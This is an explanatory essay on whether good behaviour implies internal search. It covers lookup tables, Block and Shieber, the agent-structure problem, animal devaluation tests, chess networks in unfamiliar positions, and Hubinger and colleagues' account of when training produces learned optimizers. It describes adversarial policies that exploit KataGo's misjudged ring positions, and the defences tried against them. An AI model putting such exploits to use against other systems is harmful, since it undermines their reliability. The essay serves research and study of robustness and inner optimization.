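| Chess policy that scores 30 moves | Yes, read literally | Yes, against weaker opponents | Control, with selection one move deep | Yes | Yes |
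| Thermostat | No | Yes, with the room | Control | Yes, modestly | Yes |

### Words and predictions

The disagreement about Controller B is over how to use the word "optimizer". Both sides can agree that B considers no alternatives, that an engineer did the optimizing beforehand, and that the cart returns to the mark after a shove. They will also predict the same pushes from B, even after the penalty on effort changes or the motor gets stronger.

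Whether the program that solves for the minimum counts as an optimizer is also mostly a question of wording. Like A, it can take a new objective and act on it at once, which makes it useful and potentially dangerous. Hubinger and colleagues could include it by requiring that a system either search for the best option under its objective or solve for it directly. The shortened version of A raises a more practical question. It still searches but no longer contains its cost function, so nobody could redirect it by editing an objective.

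People usually don't know the mechanism inside a trained network, so the disagreements become predictions. One is about whether the network contains an objective that someone could find and change, as one can in A, and whether its behaviour would then follow the new objective. Another is about whether it can find good actions where nothing it has stored applies. Demski's and Everitt's objections lead to a third, that a system with no internal search could pursue a goal competently enough, in enough different situations, to be dangerous. Experiments could settle the first two for a particular network even if people disagree about what to call it. The third depends on how wide a range of situations stored competence can cover, which the footnote in *Risks from Learned Optimization* leaves open.

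## What does the lookup table show about behaviour and inner structure?

A giant lookup table is the standard counterexample to the inference that a system must be working out its actions internally if it keeps finding good ones. That inference is natural when nobody can read the system's mechanism. Philosophers first used the example in a debate about intelligence, and alignment researchers later used it to ask what agents' behaviour reveals about their design.

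### Block's argument

In the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (Shieber, 2007) traces the lookup-table objection to a 1956 remark by Claude Shannon and John McCarthy. The philosopher Ned Block turned it into a full argument in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981).

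Block began by making the behavioural view of intelligence as strong as he could. Passing a single test proves little, because human judges are easy to fool. ELIZA, a program of about 200 lines that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words, was so convincing that its author's secretary asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. Block therefore left out the judge and considered defining intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to any series of remarks, "whatever they may be". By intelligence he meant having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than other people. People who are paralysed or pretending to be stupid still have this capacity. It is also hard to see how anything could fake it, since a system that pretended this well would apparently have to be intelligent.

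Block then described a machine that meets the definition. People can type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour. In his example, a huge team of programmers goes through them and writes one sensible reply to every remark the judge could make at every point, perhaps by asking what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. The machine stores the replies in a tree. When the judge types something, the machine follows the matching branch and prints the reply there.

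The argument then has four premises:

1. On the behavioural view, any system that can reply sensibly to whatever the judge types is intelligent.
2. For a test of any fixed length, a machine could in principle store a sensible reply for every point in every possible conversation.
3. That machine can reply sensibly to whatever the judge types.
4. The machine is not intelligent.

It follows that the behavioural view is false, and that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it.

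Block supports the fourth premise with a story about a man who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves in his game against the other. His play is therefore no evidence that he is good at chess. Block says the machine itself "has the intelligence of a toaster", because its replies are second-hand in the same way. If it produces a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun.

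Block excludes only one kind of processing. He does not claim that every intelligent being must think as humans do, and he would call Martians intelligent even if their minds worked quite differently. He says the machine lacks the "richness" that intelligence requires, and he admits that he can't say exactly what this richness is. But you can reject a definition of life that includes paper clips without having a better one.

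The machine fails if the test runs longer than its programmers planned for. Block replies to this objection that people have a limit too, since nobody could pass a 500-year test.

### From intelligence to optimization

The same argument applies to optimization. Suppose we take a planner that predicts the results of many actions and picks the best, run it on every history of observations that could occur within some number of steps, and store its choices in a table. For that many steps, a system that follows the table steers exactly as the planner would and recovers from the same disturbances, but it doesn't compare actions. Good steering therefore doesn't imply that a system weighs alternatives.

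This version of the argument is better supported than Block's. His fourth premise depends on an intuition about what intelligence is, whereas the claim that the table compares no actions follows from the table's description. The program does have to search the table, but it looks for the entry that matches the input rather than the one that scores best.

The example is also more realistic in this form. A program that plays chess endings from the Syzygy tablebases looks only one move ahead, but it never gives away a win that an unlimited search would have kept.

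None of this affects definitions of an optimizer that refer only to results. The table is an optimizer under those definitions, whatever its internal structure. It would be a mistake to assume that a system contains a search because it meets one of them.

### Does it matter that the table could never exist?

Block himself estimates the number of conversations at 10^1500. He starts from the psychologist George Miller's estimate that English has about 10^30 grammatical 20-word sentences, then supposes that 10^15 of them make sense and that an hour's test would use about 100. No such machine could be built from ordinary matter, but Block thinks this is irrelevant. The behavioural view is a claim about what intelligence *is*, so a merely possible counterexample is enough to refute it.

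Daniel Dennett suggested amending the definition to require that the system produce its replies without exponential growth in search. Block answered that this concedes his point, because the new condition is about internal processing. He also thought that if a system must avoid exponential growth altogether, human beings may not qualify, and that if it only has to postpone the growth for long enough, some version of his machine might.

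Shieber accepts that the machine is logically possible, but argues that a conversation can test for the extra condition. He models this test on the *interactive proof*, a technique from computer science in which someone demonstrates a claim by answering random questions. Suppose a friend claims that two complicated networks of points and lines differ in more than their labels. You secretly pick one, scramble its labels, and ask which one it was. If the networks differed only in their labels, your friend would have to guess, and the chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is about one in a million.

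Shieber applies the same reasoning to conversations. Suppose a machine can handle no more than half of all possible conversations of some length, and a judge tries k of them at random. The probability that it handles more than three quarters of the sample is less than

e^(−k/16),

which is about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations and 1 in 10^27 for 1,000. A machine that does this well can therefore almost certainly handle more than half of the conversations that nobody tried. If it works by memorization, it must have stored replies for all of those too.

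The observable universe is too small to store a lookup table with an entry for every plausible conversation. English text carries roughly one bit of information per character, so the number of plausible texts about doubles with each added character. Shieber estimates that the universe can store at most 10^200 bits. The number of texts passes that limit at about 670 characters, which take less than a minute to say. Even if the capacity were 10^1000 times larger, a Turing test of about 800 words would be long enough to rule out such a table.

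A later paper, *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (Shieber, 2014), lowers the limit further, to about 27 seconds, by excluding entries stored too far away for a signal to arrive before the test ends. The limit falls to 18 seconds if, as work on quantum gravity suggests, the information a region can hold depends on its surface area rather than its volume. A table with a radius of one mile, storing a trillion bits in each cubic centimetre, would cover less than six seconds of conversation.

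Block and Shieber are both right, because they answer different questions. Behaviour alone doesn't rule out the table, but behaviour together with a very safe assumption about physics does, provided the questions are a fair sample of a space too large to store. Shieber warns about the "cooked demo", in which the questioner keeps to topics the program is prepared for, so the transcript shows nothing about its general ability. The cart's table has only 801 entries, so physical limits can't rule it out.

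Ruling out a lookup table still leaves many other mechanisms that could produce the same behaviour. Block suggested combining a smaller set of stored conversations with tricks like ELIZA's. Shieber claims to have defeated the memorization argument, but not to have proved that passing the Turing test is sufficient for intelligence.

### Where did the entries come from?

Another reply is that somebody had to work out what to put in the table. Yudkowsky (2008), in *GAZP vs. GLUT*, uses this reply in an argument about consciousness. He imagines a table that reproduces a human brain's response to every possible input, so that the body it controls writes philosophy papers about its inner life. Such a table is extremely improbable, and he argues that we should trace that improbability to its source. The obvious way to make the table is to compute its entries from a detailed description of a brain.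 In that case, a conscious process is the cause of what the table outputs about consciousness, much as a person at the other end of a call is the cause of the words that come out of a mobile phone.

Yudkowsky argues that making the table at random doesn't avoid the problem. If someone generates every possible table and picks one that talks like a human, the consciousness is in whatever did the picking. If a philosopher stipulates that a random draw produced the right table, Yudkowsky traces the improbability to the philosopher, who chose that case from all the possible ones.

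Anyone who finds a correct table for the cart can be confident that luck didn't produce it. Suppose the motor accepts pushes in steps of 0.005, which gives 401 choices. Exactly one is best at each of the 801 positions, so a table filled in at random has a 1 in 401^801 chance of being right everywhere, or about 1 in 10^2085.

But the calculation doesn't show that a search produced the table. Controller B's rule generates all 801 entries, and the engineer found that rule by algebra. Trying short formulas at random would also produce the table far sooner than trying whole tables at random. The origin reply is therefore most convincing for behaviour that no short rule can generate.

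Block had already answered this reply in a footnote. He grants that his machine echoes its programmers, but says that this isn't what makes it unintelligent. A machine with the same contents that came about by "cosmic accident" would be just as unintelligent, because its processing would be just as elementary. Yudkowsky reaches nearly the same conclusion, writing that if someone drew the right table by pure chance, it would not, in his opinion, be conscious.

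The same holds for optimization. Neither a table filled in by luck nor one filled in by Controller A compares any pushes. The origin reply supports the conclusion that something optimized at some time, which is often worth knowing, but it doesn't show that the table contains an optimizer.

McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, uses the table's origin to attack Block's fourth premise. He supposes that cognitive science eventually produces a working computer model of a mind. An automatic procedure could then turn the model into a table, much as software tools rewrite a program to make it run faster, and nobody would have to think up the replies. McDermott argues that if we attribute mental states to the original model, we should attribute them to the table too, so we can't dismiss the table's intelligence out of hand.

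This is a serious objection to Block, because it is hard to say at which step of the transformation a mind would disappear. It is much easier to say when a search disappears, because the comparisons all happen while Controller A is being turned into a table, and the finished table makes none.

McDermott also points out that the table has to store delays as well as words. Aunt Bertha would take longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702, and a judge would notice if both answers came equally fast. Response times can be evidence of how a system works, since a search often takes longer on harder cases, but they aren't conclusive because a table can reproduce the same delays.

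### Does agent-like behaviour imply agent-like architecture?

In 2019, Scott Garrabrant, a researcher in the theory of agents, asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. He left both terms open, but suggested that agent-like architecture could, for example, mean a system that has a goal and a model of the world, and searches through its possible outputs for one that the model predicts will achieve the goal.

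Garrabrant said that a giant lookup table is not *directly* a counterexample, because using an agent-like architecture to search for the table might be the only way to get it. He said the same of a program that prints every possible table. Such a program can be very short, and its output includes a table that behaves like an agent, but you may need an agent-like architecture to find that table. In the cart's case, the program would print 401^801 tables, and you would need a number with more than 2,000 digits to specify the right one.

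His full conjecture therefore allows the architecture to be in the program itself, in its causal history, or in the process that brought the program to your attention. He compared the theorem he wanted to the claim that correlation does imply causation. Even if neither of two correlated things causes the other, the correlation has some causal explanation, such as a common cause or the way someone selected the data.

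This weakens the conjecture so that the lookup table is no longer a counterexample. The weaker claim is little help in finding out whether a particular network contains a planner, because the planner could instead be in the network's past or in the person who chose it. The weaker claim may also be false. In the discussion that followed, one person offered an ant colony as a counterexample. The colony behaves like an agent, but evolution produced it, and evolution has no model of the world and plans nothing. Evolution does optimize, so a conjecture that required only some optimizing process in the history would be consistent with this example.

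John Wentworth restated the question in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022), and Altair began to put it into mathematical form in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (2024). Altair's working hypothesis is that an agent has three parts: a model of the world that it updates from observations, a planning module that proposes actions and predicts their results, and a representation of its values that it uses to choose between those results. The *agent structure problem* is to find the conditions under which good performance implies something like this structure.

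The method starts with a large class of policies, runs each one in many different environments, and keeps only those that perform well. Lookup tables could still be among them, so Altair also limits the length of a policy's description. Because a table grows exponentially with time, the limit eventually excludes it. Another option is to keep adding environments until the table lacks a row for some situation.

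The theorem would then have roughly this form. Let s(π) be the degree of agent structure in a policy π, from 0 for a table to 1 for an ideal agent. The theorem would supply a function g for which

s(π) ≥ g(ε, t, ℓ),

where ε is how far the policy falls short of ideal performance, t is how long it has run, and ℓ is the limit on its length. Ideally g would approach 1 as the shortfall shrank and the run grew longer. The limit ℓ can't be too strict, since at some point it would exclude the agents as well.

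Altair's group of seven did not prove such a theorem, and Altair says the idea isn't yet precise enough to count as a conjecture, because nobody has defined s. The idea could also be false, because some policies may perform perfectly in the long run without any agent structure. Altair would find a proof of that equally exciting.

### What an inference from behaviour needs

The lookup table shows that good performance, however extensive, does not logically imply that a system searches, plans or represents a goal. Inferring inner structure from behaviour also requires premises that rule out the alternatives, and a lookup table is only one of those alternatives.

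Short rules are harder to exclude. Controller B performs perfectly, runs indefinitely and takes one line to describe, so in the cart problem even the best possible g would be zero. Altair gives the similar example of a policy that solves every loop-free maze by following the left-hand wall. He concludes that the environments have to be varied enough that such simple policies fail.

But variety may force a policy to learn about its environment without forcing it to search. Suppose the motor's strength m is different in each environment and the controller isn't told what it is. The cart moves from x to x + mu, and the cost is (x + mu)² + u². Controller B now fails when m is 5, as it did in the previous section. A slightly longer rule succeeds. After each push, it divides the distance the cart moved by the size of the push to get m, and then it pushes

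u = −mx/(m² + 1),

or as near to this as the motor allows. If it starts by assuming that m is 1, its first push from x = 1 sends the cart to −1.5. It then calculates that m is 5, and its next push brings the cart to about −0.06. This controller has a very simple model of its world, and it updates the model from observation. It still considers only one push at a time. Good performance across these environments would be evidence for one part of Altair's structure, the model of the world, but not for the planning module.

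To infer that a system does extensive work at run time, you also need a reason to think that no short, fast rule could do the same job. Complexity theory sometimes provides one. Jonsson and Bäckström showed that, under a standard assumption, some families of planning problems have no universal plan that is both small and fast. A system of modest size that solved every problem in such a family would have to compute for a very long time on some of them, whatever its internal design. This argument doesn't apply to a network that only usually succeeds, since stored rules could cover most cases.

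## How do the two kinds behave in conditions they were not built for?

Conditions can change in three ways for a system that acts. It may reach a new state, its actions may start to have different effects (new dynamics), or people may want a different result from it (a new objective). Direct optimization can help with each, but only if the system has an accurate model of what its actions do and an up-to-date objective.

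### States, dynamics and objectives

Controller A handles a new state more easily than any other change. If the cart starts at x = 50, A solves the problem as usual and pushes at full force. Controller B's rule gives the same push. The lookup table has no entry beyond x = 4, and the straight line fitted to positions between −4 and 4 gives a push of about −17, far outside the permitted range. New states therefore cause trouble for mappings built from a limited set of cases, but not for every mapping.

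Both controllers can fail under new dynamics, as they did when the motor became five times as strong. Someone can correct A's model by replacing x + u with x + 5u in its cost function. The best push from x = 1 is then about −0.19, which takes the cart to 0.04. But A won't find that push with its old step size of 0.1, because the cost now changes so steeply with u that A's guesses jump between −1 and 1 forever. It needs a step size below about 0.038. A search procedure tuned to familiar problems may need adjusting along with the model.

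For a new objective, take the tripled penalty on effort, which changes the best push from −x/2 to −x/4. At x = 2, A pushes −0.5 and pays

(2 − 0.5)² + 3(0.5)² = 3.

B and the lookup table still push −1, for a total penalty of 1² + 3(1)² = 4. At every position between −2 and 2 except the mark, the old rule's total penalty is a third higher than the new rule's.

A does better only because someone has entered the new cost function. Without that update, it would push −1 too. A wrong update would make it do worse than B. If someone tripled the penalty by mistake, A would push −0.5 from x = 2 and have a true cost of 2.5, compared with 2 for B.

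A fixed mapping can also adapt if what changes is one of its inputs. With the penalty left as a variable c, the algebra gives u = −x/(1 + c), within the motor's limits. A controller that applies this formula switches to −x/4 as soon as c becomes 3, without searching. It still could not adapt to the stronger motor, because the formula has no input for the motor's strength.

### The devaluation test

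You can't directly edit an animal's cost function, but you can make a reward worthless to it. An animal that has stored the value of an action should then keep taking that action for a while, whereas one that works out what the action leads to should stop.

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one type of food and gave them a second type that didn't depend on pressing. Then, away from the lever, one group acquired an aversion to the food they had worked for, and a control group to the other food. When the rats returned to the lever, the first group pressed less than the control group. A general loss of appetite can't explain the difference, because both groups had acquired a food aversion, and further tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong.

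The lever delivered no food during the main test. If it had, a rat relying on stored values could have pressed, tasted the food and lowered the value it had stored. Without food, the rats could respond to the change only by combining what they had learned at the lever with what they had learned elsewhere.

Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, explained this test in reinforcement learning terms. A *cached value* is a single number for an action in a situation, such as 1 for pressing the lever. It doesn't record which food pressing produces, so spoiling the food leaves the value at 1. A tree search instead follows the steps that come after the action. Pressing the lever releases food, going to the food tray obtains it, and the food is now worth nothing, so pressing is worth nothing too.

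Rats seem to do both. After moderate training they press less for a devalued food, but after extensive training they often keep pressing. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* credits Adams with discovering this change. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain, still press less for a devalued food after extensive training. Rats with damage to certain parts of the prefrontal cortex keep pressing even after moderate training.

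Daw and colleagues proposed that the brain runs both systems and uses whichever is more certain of its estimate. Search makes better use of limited experience because each new observation immediately affects the estimated value of every action that leads up to it, while the same information spreads back through cached values only one step at a time. But Daw and colleagues assumed that every step of a search adds some error, whereas looking up a stored value adds almost none. With enough training, the cached value of pressing the lever becomes more reliable than the estimate from search.

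This also accounts for two exceptions. Going to the food tray is only one step from the food, so a search for its value introduces little error, and rats remain sensitive there even after long training. They also remain sensitive when they have two actions for two different foods, because their experience is split between the actions and the cached values stay uncertain. Simulations of the model reproduced all these patterns. The evidence for the food-tray exception is weaker than for the other patterns, because the difference was significant only when the experimenters pooled several groups of rats.

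Later experiments show that long training doesn't always produce a habit. *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* (2022) reports that rats pressing for alcohol were still sensitive to devaluation after at least 100 sessions. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (2018) describes five failed attempts to induce habits in people, and reports finding only one earlier experimental design in which overtraining had done so. These results challenge the claim about when animals switch to stored values, but not the logic of the devaluation test, which can still show that an animal is currently relying on them.

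### Passing the test without searching

An animal that passes the devaluation test may still not be searching. It could have stored where its actions lead, rather than how valuable they are. A *successor representation* does this by recording, for each state, how often the system can expect to visit every other state later on. The values then come from one multiplication,

V = r + γTr + γ²T²r + … = Mr,

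where r lists the reward in each state, T has the probabilities of moving from one state to another under the present policy, and γ makes later rewards count for less. The stored matrix M is the sum I + γT + γ²T² + …. As *Reward Bases* points out, if the rewards change, a system that has stored M can calculate the correct values for its present policy at once.

*Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes a task for people that separates a change in rewards from a change in dynamics. Participants first see two sequences of three pictures, each followed by a different reward. Later they see the sequences only from the second picture onward. In one condition, the two rewards have swapped places. In the other, the third pictures have swapped places and kept their old rewards, so each second picture now leads to the other sequence's third picture and reward. Participants then choose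 which of the two first pictures they would rather start from.

Suppose the first sequence originally ended in a reward of 10 and the second in a reward of 1. Cached values would still favour the first sequence in both conditions, because the participants never saw that sequence's first picture again. A full search would choose correctly in both. A successor representation would handle the swapped rewards but not the swapped pictures, because M would still show the old third picture following the first. According to *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction*, experiments by Momennejad and colleagues found that people have difficulty with the second kind of change.

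Like the cart controller that takes the penalty c as an input, the successor representation responds immediately to a new objective but fails when the dynamics change. Neither compares alternative plans.

### A chess network in unfamiliar positions

The devaluation test changes only the objective, whereas experiments with chess variants can also change the states. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a 270-million-parameter network by behavioural cloning on Ruoss and colleagues' ChessBench dataset. They first removed about 2.5 million positions that can arise only after a pawn has promoted, such as those with three white queens, so that the training data contained nothing like them. They also let the network choose any move, including illegal ones.

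| Positions | Legal moves | Agreement with Stockfish's first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
| Puzzles with promoted pieces | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| Ordinary games | 100% | 56.3% |
| Games with extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Many knights and rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% |

The network's grasp of the rules carries over well to unfamiliar positions. It made a legal move in 96.5% of positions from Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces behind the pawns at the start of the game. In the puzzles with promoted pieces, its only illegal moves involved a *pinned* piece, one that can't move without exposing its own king to attack. It made this mistake in only 4 of the 342 positions where a piece was pinned.

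The quality of the network's moves is harder to judge. Its agreement with Stockfish fell from 56.3% in ordinary games to 22.7% in Chess960 openings, but there are usually several good ways to open a game, so a player can choose well without matching Stockfish. The network's move was among Stockfish's top ten 88.8% of the time, which is weak evidence of skill. Neither program moved a pawn by just one square in these openings, which left about 12 moves to choose from, so a random choice among them would be in the top ten 83% of the time. The network's move was in the top three 52% of the time, which is better evidence because a random choice would be there only 25% of the time.

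The puzzles make a fairer comparison because they usually have only one good move. On them, the unfamiliar pieces lowered agreement by less than three percentage points.

The network did worst on boards with two to four white rooks and as many as 15 white knights against a lone black king. It chose Stockfish's top move in 2% of them and one of Stockfish's top ten in 13.8%. Mészáros and colleagues conclude that it could not adapt to positions this extreme. The training labels may be part of the reason, because White is so far ahead that many moves probably win, and ChessBench's labels barely distinguish one winning move from another. But that can't explain why about one move in ten was illegal.

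Full games against Stockfish show a clearer loss of strength. Mészáros and colleagues ran tournaments between the network and five versions of Stockfish, weakened to levels 0 to 4 out of 20, with 100 games between each pair. The ratings in each tournament average zero. In standard chess the network was rated +88, ahead of levels 0, 1 and 2. In Chess960 it was rated −110 and beat only level 0. Its rating relative to the average of its five opponents fell by about 240 points, even though full-strength Stockfish had played the first ten moves for both sides.

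Against the players on Lichess, the network seemed to do about as well in Chess960 as in standard chess, with ratings of 1571 and 1550. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that the shuffled pieces hurt both sides because people also depend on memorized openings and familiar patterns, whereas Stockfish's search works the same way in either game. The two games may also attract different players, since 1571 put the network ahead of 42.9% of Chess960 players, while 1550 put it ahead of 48.5% of standard chess players.

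Horde changes the objective too. White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all the pawns. Ordinary Stockfish can't play Horde because its objective is checkmate, and White has no king to checkmate. The researchers had to use Fairy-Stockfish, a version with the rules of many variants built in. Here, a direct optimizer needed someone to update its objective before it could use its search.

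The network could play Horde without any update, but badly. It finished last with a rating of −350, behind even the weakest version of Fairy-Stockfish, and its Lichess rating was 1178. It won 76 of its 250 games as Black and 31 of 250 as White. As White it had the usual aim of checkmate but only pawns to attack with. Its aim as Black was new, to capture all of White's pieces, but capturing pieces is also a good habit in ordinary chess. A stored policy may therefore cope with a new objective when its old behaviour also serves that objective.

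These experiments tested only one network, which was not strong. Ruoss and colleagues' largest network played far better against people on Lichess, and a better network might also adapt better.

### Go programs that search and still lose

A system can search part of the way and use stored values for the rest, as Daw and colleagues suggest the brain may do. Programs modelled on AlphaGo Zero work like this, so they can play badly if the stored values are wrong. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes such a fault in KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program.

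Researchers trained an *adversary*, a second program that learned by playing against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see the network's parameters. Its training used about 14% as much computation as KataGo's. It learned to lure KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then capture the whole ring. The adversary is otherwise weak at Go, and human amateurs beat it easily.

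Against KataGo without search, the adversary won all 1,000 games. When KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, which makes it much stronger than the best human players, the adversary still won 97.3% of games. It won 82% against a million positions per move and 72% against 10 million. These last two figures come from only 50 games each. Searching 10 million positions can take over an hour per move on good consumer hardware.

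The fault is in KataGo's value network, which puts its chance of winning above 99% for most of a losing game. The estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture. If the search stops before the capture on every line of play it explores, all the moves look equally safe.

Looking far enough ahead would solve the problem, but the required search grows quickly with depth. A search that considered only two moves at every turn could look 11 moves ahead with 4,096 positions and 22 moves ahead with 10 million. KataGo searches more selectively, but the example shows why 2,400 times as much computation may not expose a distant threat.

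A person can exploit the same fault without a computer. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then beat a highly ranked KataGo program in more than 90% of their games online. The expert also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, a very large advantage.

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small fraction of its training games from ring positions. The original adversary then lost all 50 games against a newer version that searched only 32 positions per move. But after further training, the adversary won 47% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move and 17.5% when it searched 100,000.

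Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three stronger defences. They attacked later versions of KataGo that had trained on many more ring positions. They ran nine rounds in which an adversary looked for a new attack and KataGo then trained against it. Finally, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer, in case the old design was poor at judging large groups of stones.

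| Program under attack | Positions searched per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023, a different attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds, a different attack | 512 | 81% |
| The same program and attack | 4,096 | 4% |
| Go program with a transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

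All but one of these attacks use some form of the ring. The exception, in the first row, tricks KataGo into giving away two stones that it can't immediately win back because of a rule against repeating positions. KataGo trained under this rule, and its network receives an input marking the moves the rule forbids.

More search helps a lot against some attacks and much less against others. The attack that won 81% of games at 512 positions per move won only 4% at 4,096, while other ring attacks still worked at 65,536. The defences also meant that new attacks took more compute to find. Each defended program beat the attacks it had trained against, but lost to variations that a human player would handle just as easily.

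The transformer learned only from games against itself, so it didn't copy its mistakes from KataGo. The original adversary still won 2.5% of games against the transformer without any special training. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the common cause. A program that always faces an equally strong copy of itself may rarely reach ring positions, and neither copy has learned how to exploit them. They don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would avoid the problem.

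These results show that a search can repeat the mistakes of the value estimate that guides it, even when its model of the rules is perfect. The adversary was trained to find positions that KataGo misjudges, so these worst cases don't show how often KataGo would fail in new positions that arise by chance.

### Is the limit generalization for one kind and computation for the other?

In *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, Millidge argues that computation and time are the main limits on a direct optimizer, while an amortized system's abilities off-distribution "depend entirely on the generalization capabilities" of its function approximator, usually a neural network. He expects amortized systems to stay close to their previous behaviour in new conditions, and thinks we could, at least in theory, predict their off-distribution behaviour before deployment from how networks improve with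 size and data.

The claim about amortized systems is close to true by definition, because after training only the mapping determines the output. But the range of conditions a mapping can handle depends on more than the type of network. Controller B works at every position because an engineer derived its rule from the whole problem, not from examples. The other controller handles a new objective because it takes the penalty as an input. In Go, two quite different networks had the same weakness, which suggests that it came from their training data. Millidge does discuss training data, as a second limit on amortized systems.

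More computation can also improve an amortized system by producing more data. One commenter under the essay argued that, with unlimited computation, a learning agent could experience every outcome, so its stored policy could eventually include anything a direct optimizer would do. Real systems can fall far short of that limit. KataGo used an enormous amount of computation for self-play and still didn't learn to judge ring positions.

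Another commenter doubted that performance on familiar cases could predict performance on unfamiliar ones, since nobody can list all the ways conditions might differ. The evidence mostly supports this doubt. The chess network's perfect record of legal moves on familiar boards didn't show that the rate would fall to 97% with extra pieces and 90% with many knights. Nor did KataGo's strength against ordinary opponents show that it would lose to a strategy that amateurs can beat. The evidence better supports Millidge's expectation that old behaviour will persist, as it did when the network played Horde by capturing pieces.

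His claim about direct optimizers holds only when the model and the objective are right. KataGo's search has the exact rules of Go, so with unlimited computation it could follow every line to the end of the game and would not need its faulty estimates. Even unlimited computation can't make up for a wrong model or objective. Ordinary Stockfish can't play Black in Horde however long it searches, and Controller A won't find the right push for the stronger motor until someone updates its cost function.

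## When would training produce search instead of stored answers?

Stockfish and KataGo search because programmers wrote search into them. Training could also produce a search that nobody wrote. It keeps parameter settings that give good outputs, and a network that searches may give better outputs than one that only applies stored rules. Hubinger and colleagues argue that training is more likely to produce search as the training situations become more varied.

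### The argument from task diversity

They start from the premise that reaching a given level of performance takes some minimum number of bits of optimization, where each bit halves the remaining options. Those bits can come from training or from the trained system's own search.

Suppose training can supply P bits in total, and the system will face N kinds of situation that each need a completely different policy. Training spends x bits on building a general search routine and divides the rest equally among special rules, one for each situation. Once built, the search routine supplies f(x) bits in whichever situation arises. Each situation therefore gets

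(P − x)/N + f(x).

(Hubinger and colleagues let x stand for the power of the search and f(x) for its cost in training, which describes the same trade-off.)

They don't specify f. Suppose it is 2√x, so that using four times as many bits makes the search twice as powerful. Putting one more bit into search then adds about 1/√x bits to every situation and takes away 1/N. The gain and loss balance at x = N². If N² is greater than P, training runs out of bits first and x = P. With P = 10,000, the best split is as follows.

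| Kinds of situation | Spent on search | Bits from rules | Bits from search | Total | Total with rules alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 990 | 20 | 1,010 | 1,000 |
| 50 | 2,500 | 150 | 100 | 250 | 200 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 0 | 200 | 200 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 0 | 200 | 200 | 10 |

With 10 situations, search hardly helps. With 100 or more, training should produce a system that relies entirely on search. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the difference with evolution. Plants face so many circumstances that evolution could give them only simple responses, while animals with brains can work out a response to a circumstance that none of their ancestors met.

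Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model, and its most important assumption is that every situation needs a completely different policy. Controller B handles every position of the cart with one rule, so N is effectively 1 for the cart. If 100 situations fall into 10 groups that can share rules, N is 10 and the case for search almost disappears. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that N is vague, because one could divide an environment into situations at several levels.

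The model also assumes that a search routine takes about the same amount of training to learn however varied the environment is, on the grounds that searching is a general algorithm. But a search needs information about which actions are available, what they lead to and how good the results are, and a more varied environment may require more of this information. If training had to supply 100 bits of it for each of 100 situations, that alone would use up all 10,000 bits.

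In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues thought most networks used stored rules rather than search, because developers spent far more computation on training a model than on running it. They considered chess and Go exceptions, and suggested that a network trained in a straightforward way to play chess well would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search. Networks that play strong chess in a single forward pass now exist, so researchers can examine them to see whether they do.

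### The argument from description length

Hubinger and colleagues also argue that if training favours short programs, it should favour search when a table of answers would be longer. Suppose each situation needs one of 1,024 possible answers. A table uses 10 bits for each situation, so a 10,000-bit search program is shorter than the table once there are more than 1,000 situations. At a million situations, the table takes 10 million bits and the search program still takes 10,000. This table stores only the answers, whereas Harwood's bound also counts the stored inputs, so by that measure the search program would become shorter with fewer situations.

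The preference could matter even when a model is trained on a single situation. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of training a model to solve one long maze. If the route passes 20,000 junctions with two exits each, storing it takes 20,000 bits. A program that can solve any maze may well be shorter, so training on that one maze could produce a system that solves all mazes.

However, if a 2,000-bit formula gave the right answers, it would always be shorter than the search program, and it would be shorter than the table after 200 situations. The search program also needs a way to recognize a good answer. If the answers are random labels, as when a classifier is trained on noise, no objective can be used to identify them and only the table works. The argument therefore applies to problems whose answers are easy to check but follow no short formula.

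### What favours stored answers

Search takes computation at run time, and a network can do only a limited amount for each output. In the example with 100 situations, suppose the network can't apply more than 30 bits of search before it has to answer. Spending more than 225 bits on the search routine then gains nothing, since 2√225 = 30. The best system gets 30 bits from search and nearly 98 from rules, which reverses the result in the table. Hubinger and colleagues expect any penalty on running time to have this effect, because it favors working things out beforehand, during training. They also speculate that the smallest possible circuit for a problem is never a mesa-optimizer.

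Depth is a separate limit. Each of Controller A's adjustments starts from the result of the previous one, so a network that made one adjustment per layer would need many layers. A network with one hidden layer of just two units can compute Controller B's rule exactly:

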